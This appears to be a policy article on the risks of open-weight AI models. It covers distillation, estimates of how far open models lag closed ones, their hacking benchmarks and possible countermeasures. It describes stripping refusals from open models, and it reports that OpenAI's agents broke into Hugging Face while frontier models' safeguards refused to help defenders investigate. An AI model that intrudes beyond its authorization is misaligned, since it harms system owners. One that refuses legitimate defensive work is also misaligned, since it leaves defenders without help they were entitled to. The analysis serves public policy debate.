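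### Theft, copying and models from abroad

A thief who steals a closed model's parameters gets everything an open release would have given away, possibly before the developer has released the model. Only the developer's security, with help from intelligence agencies, can prevent this. If the thief publishes the parameters, the developer cannot recall them, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA's after users posted them online in 2023.

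Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in. They can use distillation, which means training their own model on a better model's answers. The copy is imperfect, but its owner has full control of it. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much worse at exploits than the leading American models. A copy can learn only from the answers the original gives, and Anthropic's classifiers block many answers about exploits. If this explanation is right, safeguards on a hosted model also keep some dangerous skills out of its copies.

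American officials have little influence over what Chinese developers publish. Two Republican committee chairs want to bar US agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. That might protect the agencies from flaws in the models, but it would not stop criminals from using them.

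### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag by finding the date on which a closed model first matched an open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for general ability and hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports an earlier one by CAISI. The newest estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

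| Source and date (2026) | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, mathematics and reasoning | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | An index that combines many tests | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 on a similar range of tests | About 6 months; about 4 for hacking alone |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
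| Mozilla, September, in Tom's Hardware | The length of the tasks a model can complete, from METR's data | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | The Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |

Timing explains part of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. An estimate made on release day will therefore be lower than an average over several months.

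The results also depend on the choice of tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming tests. On an unpublished software test, which developers could not have trained for, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Mozilla campaigns for open models and CAISI belongs to the US government, so both have some interest in the result, but their estimates are not far apart.

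A model's general score is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 tied on one general index in August. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into attacks. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's score in two months through further training alone.

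### What a few months are worth

A lag of five months means safeguards on the leading model keep a new ability away from most criminals for about five months, until they can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. At the end of 2025, for example, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had also solved some by the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

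In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which took control of AISI's hardest simulated network. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer. AISI warned in July that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability.

As long as open models lag behind closed ones, each new closed model can give defenders with access to it a head start of a few months over attackers who rely on open models. This head start is worth much more in cybersecurity than against biological weapons. Once a freely available model can give someone enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, giving defenders a better model does not take that help away.

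### What others can still do

Some measures have to come before a model's release, while others work whichever model an attacker uses.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Effect on models already published |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developers, or governments if the tests are to be compulsory | None |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Developers | None |
| Duties on hosting services | Lawmakers, model-sharing sites and cloud companies | Makes altered models harder to find and run |
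| Control of chips and remote computing | Governments, chip makers and data centres | Makes large-scale use more expensive |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers, and lawmakers to bind all of them | Works whichever model the customer used |
| Software repair | Software makers, network owners and developers who give early access | Removes flaws that any model could find |

**Tests before release.** In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks so that it and selected security partners could test the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after publication. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 only four days before its parameters were due, and neither had the power to stop the release. Testers should also examine a version with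 the refusals removed, since criminals will use one. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so its results may understate what an altered copy can do.

The Trump administration told developers in the summer that it would not put open models through its voluntary safety tests. It supports these models because they give start-ups a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. But testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a closed model can still block it, but the developer of an open model can't block it in copies that people have already downloaded.

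A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its open GPT-OSS models. Removing such a model's refusals would reveal less, because it never learned the material. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this method could make a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious requests. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone spread disease by working from publicly available material. The method is also less promising against hacking, because hacking skill is hard to separate from general skill with software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to build a better programming agent and included training that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them.

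**Duties on hosting services.** Sites such as Hugging Face distribute many altered models, and lawmakers could require them to remove the most dangerous ones. GitHub bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that could be used to build them because security researchers learn from it. Some defenders of open models say altered models help researchers too. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, finds this plausible but thinks the potential harm is greater, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Removal would not delete existing copies, but it would deter people who do not know where else to look.

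Cloud companies may have more influence, because the best open models are too large for ordinary computers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, needed just to store them is:

753 / 80 ≈ 9.4, so at least 10 chips

Ten such chips cost about $310,000 in 2025. A criminal without that much money would have to rent chips or use a copy that someone else hosts, and the company providing either could check its customers. But this obstacle does not last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year. Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 Flash, which is less than half the size of the full model. A developer who blogs at jyn.dev argues that almost anyone with some savings can already run it day and night.

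**Control of chips and remote computing.** Export controls cannot retrieve a file that is already on thousands of computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint because developers need many of them to train the next model. If Chinese companies had fewer, the lag would probably grow, giving defenders more time. The controls would also have to cover rented chips, because a company can train a model in a foreign data centre without importing any chips.

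Export controls on chips are difficult to enforce. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties in Congress are pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Such controls would do nothing about open models from American companies, and they would burden Chinese firms that have no connection with misuse.

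Someone who wants to build a virus from a model's instructions may need to buy custom-made DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks are equally useful whether the customer got help from an open model, a jailbroken one or a textbook. But an attacker could order from the least careful supplier, so governments would have to make screening compulsory and agree on common rules. Screening also cannot stop an attacker who obtains a pathogen in some other way.

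**Software repair.** Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. That was about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to better models and better techniques for directing them. No later open model can exploit those flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

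But a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can sometimes read a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and users need to install them promptly. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test each update on equipment that patients depend on.

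### The case for open release

In July 2026 technology companies signed Nvidia's open letter in defence of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions, and says that open models strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI more widely. It also argues that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", because they too can be breached or misused. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which joined later.

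Open models give users several things that hosted models cannot. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and adapt it to its own work. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. No company or official can take away a downloaded model, whereas customers lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June. Permanence is therefore one of the main attractions of open release, as well as what makes it dangerous.

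Open models can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on American frontier models blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Attackers also use open tools. Axios reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

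Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheaper open ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many safety concerns are sincere but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

Much of the disagreement shrinks if one asks what a particular release adds. Amazon published its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Moonshot published the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. Criminals already had access to a better open model, so Ergo probably added little to the danger, while it gave American companies a domestic alternative. A model that would be the first to make a dangerous ability freely available calls for the most caution.

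The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that could work along these lines. Leading developers would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had judged the risks. In return, competition law would let the companies cooperate against theft and distillation. The evaluators would have to test each one for specific dangers, since a model that trails Kimi in general ability could still be better at biology.
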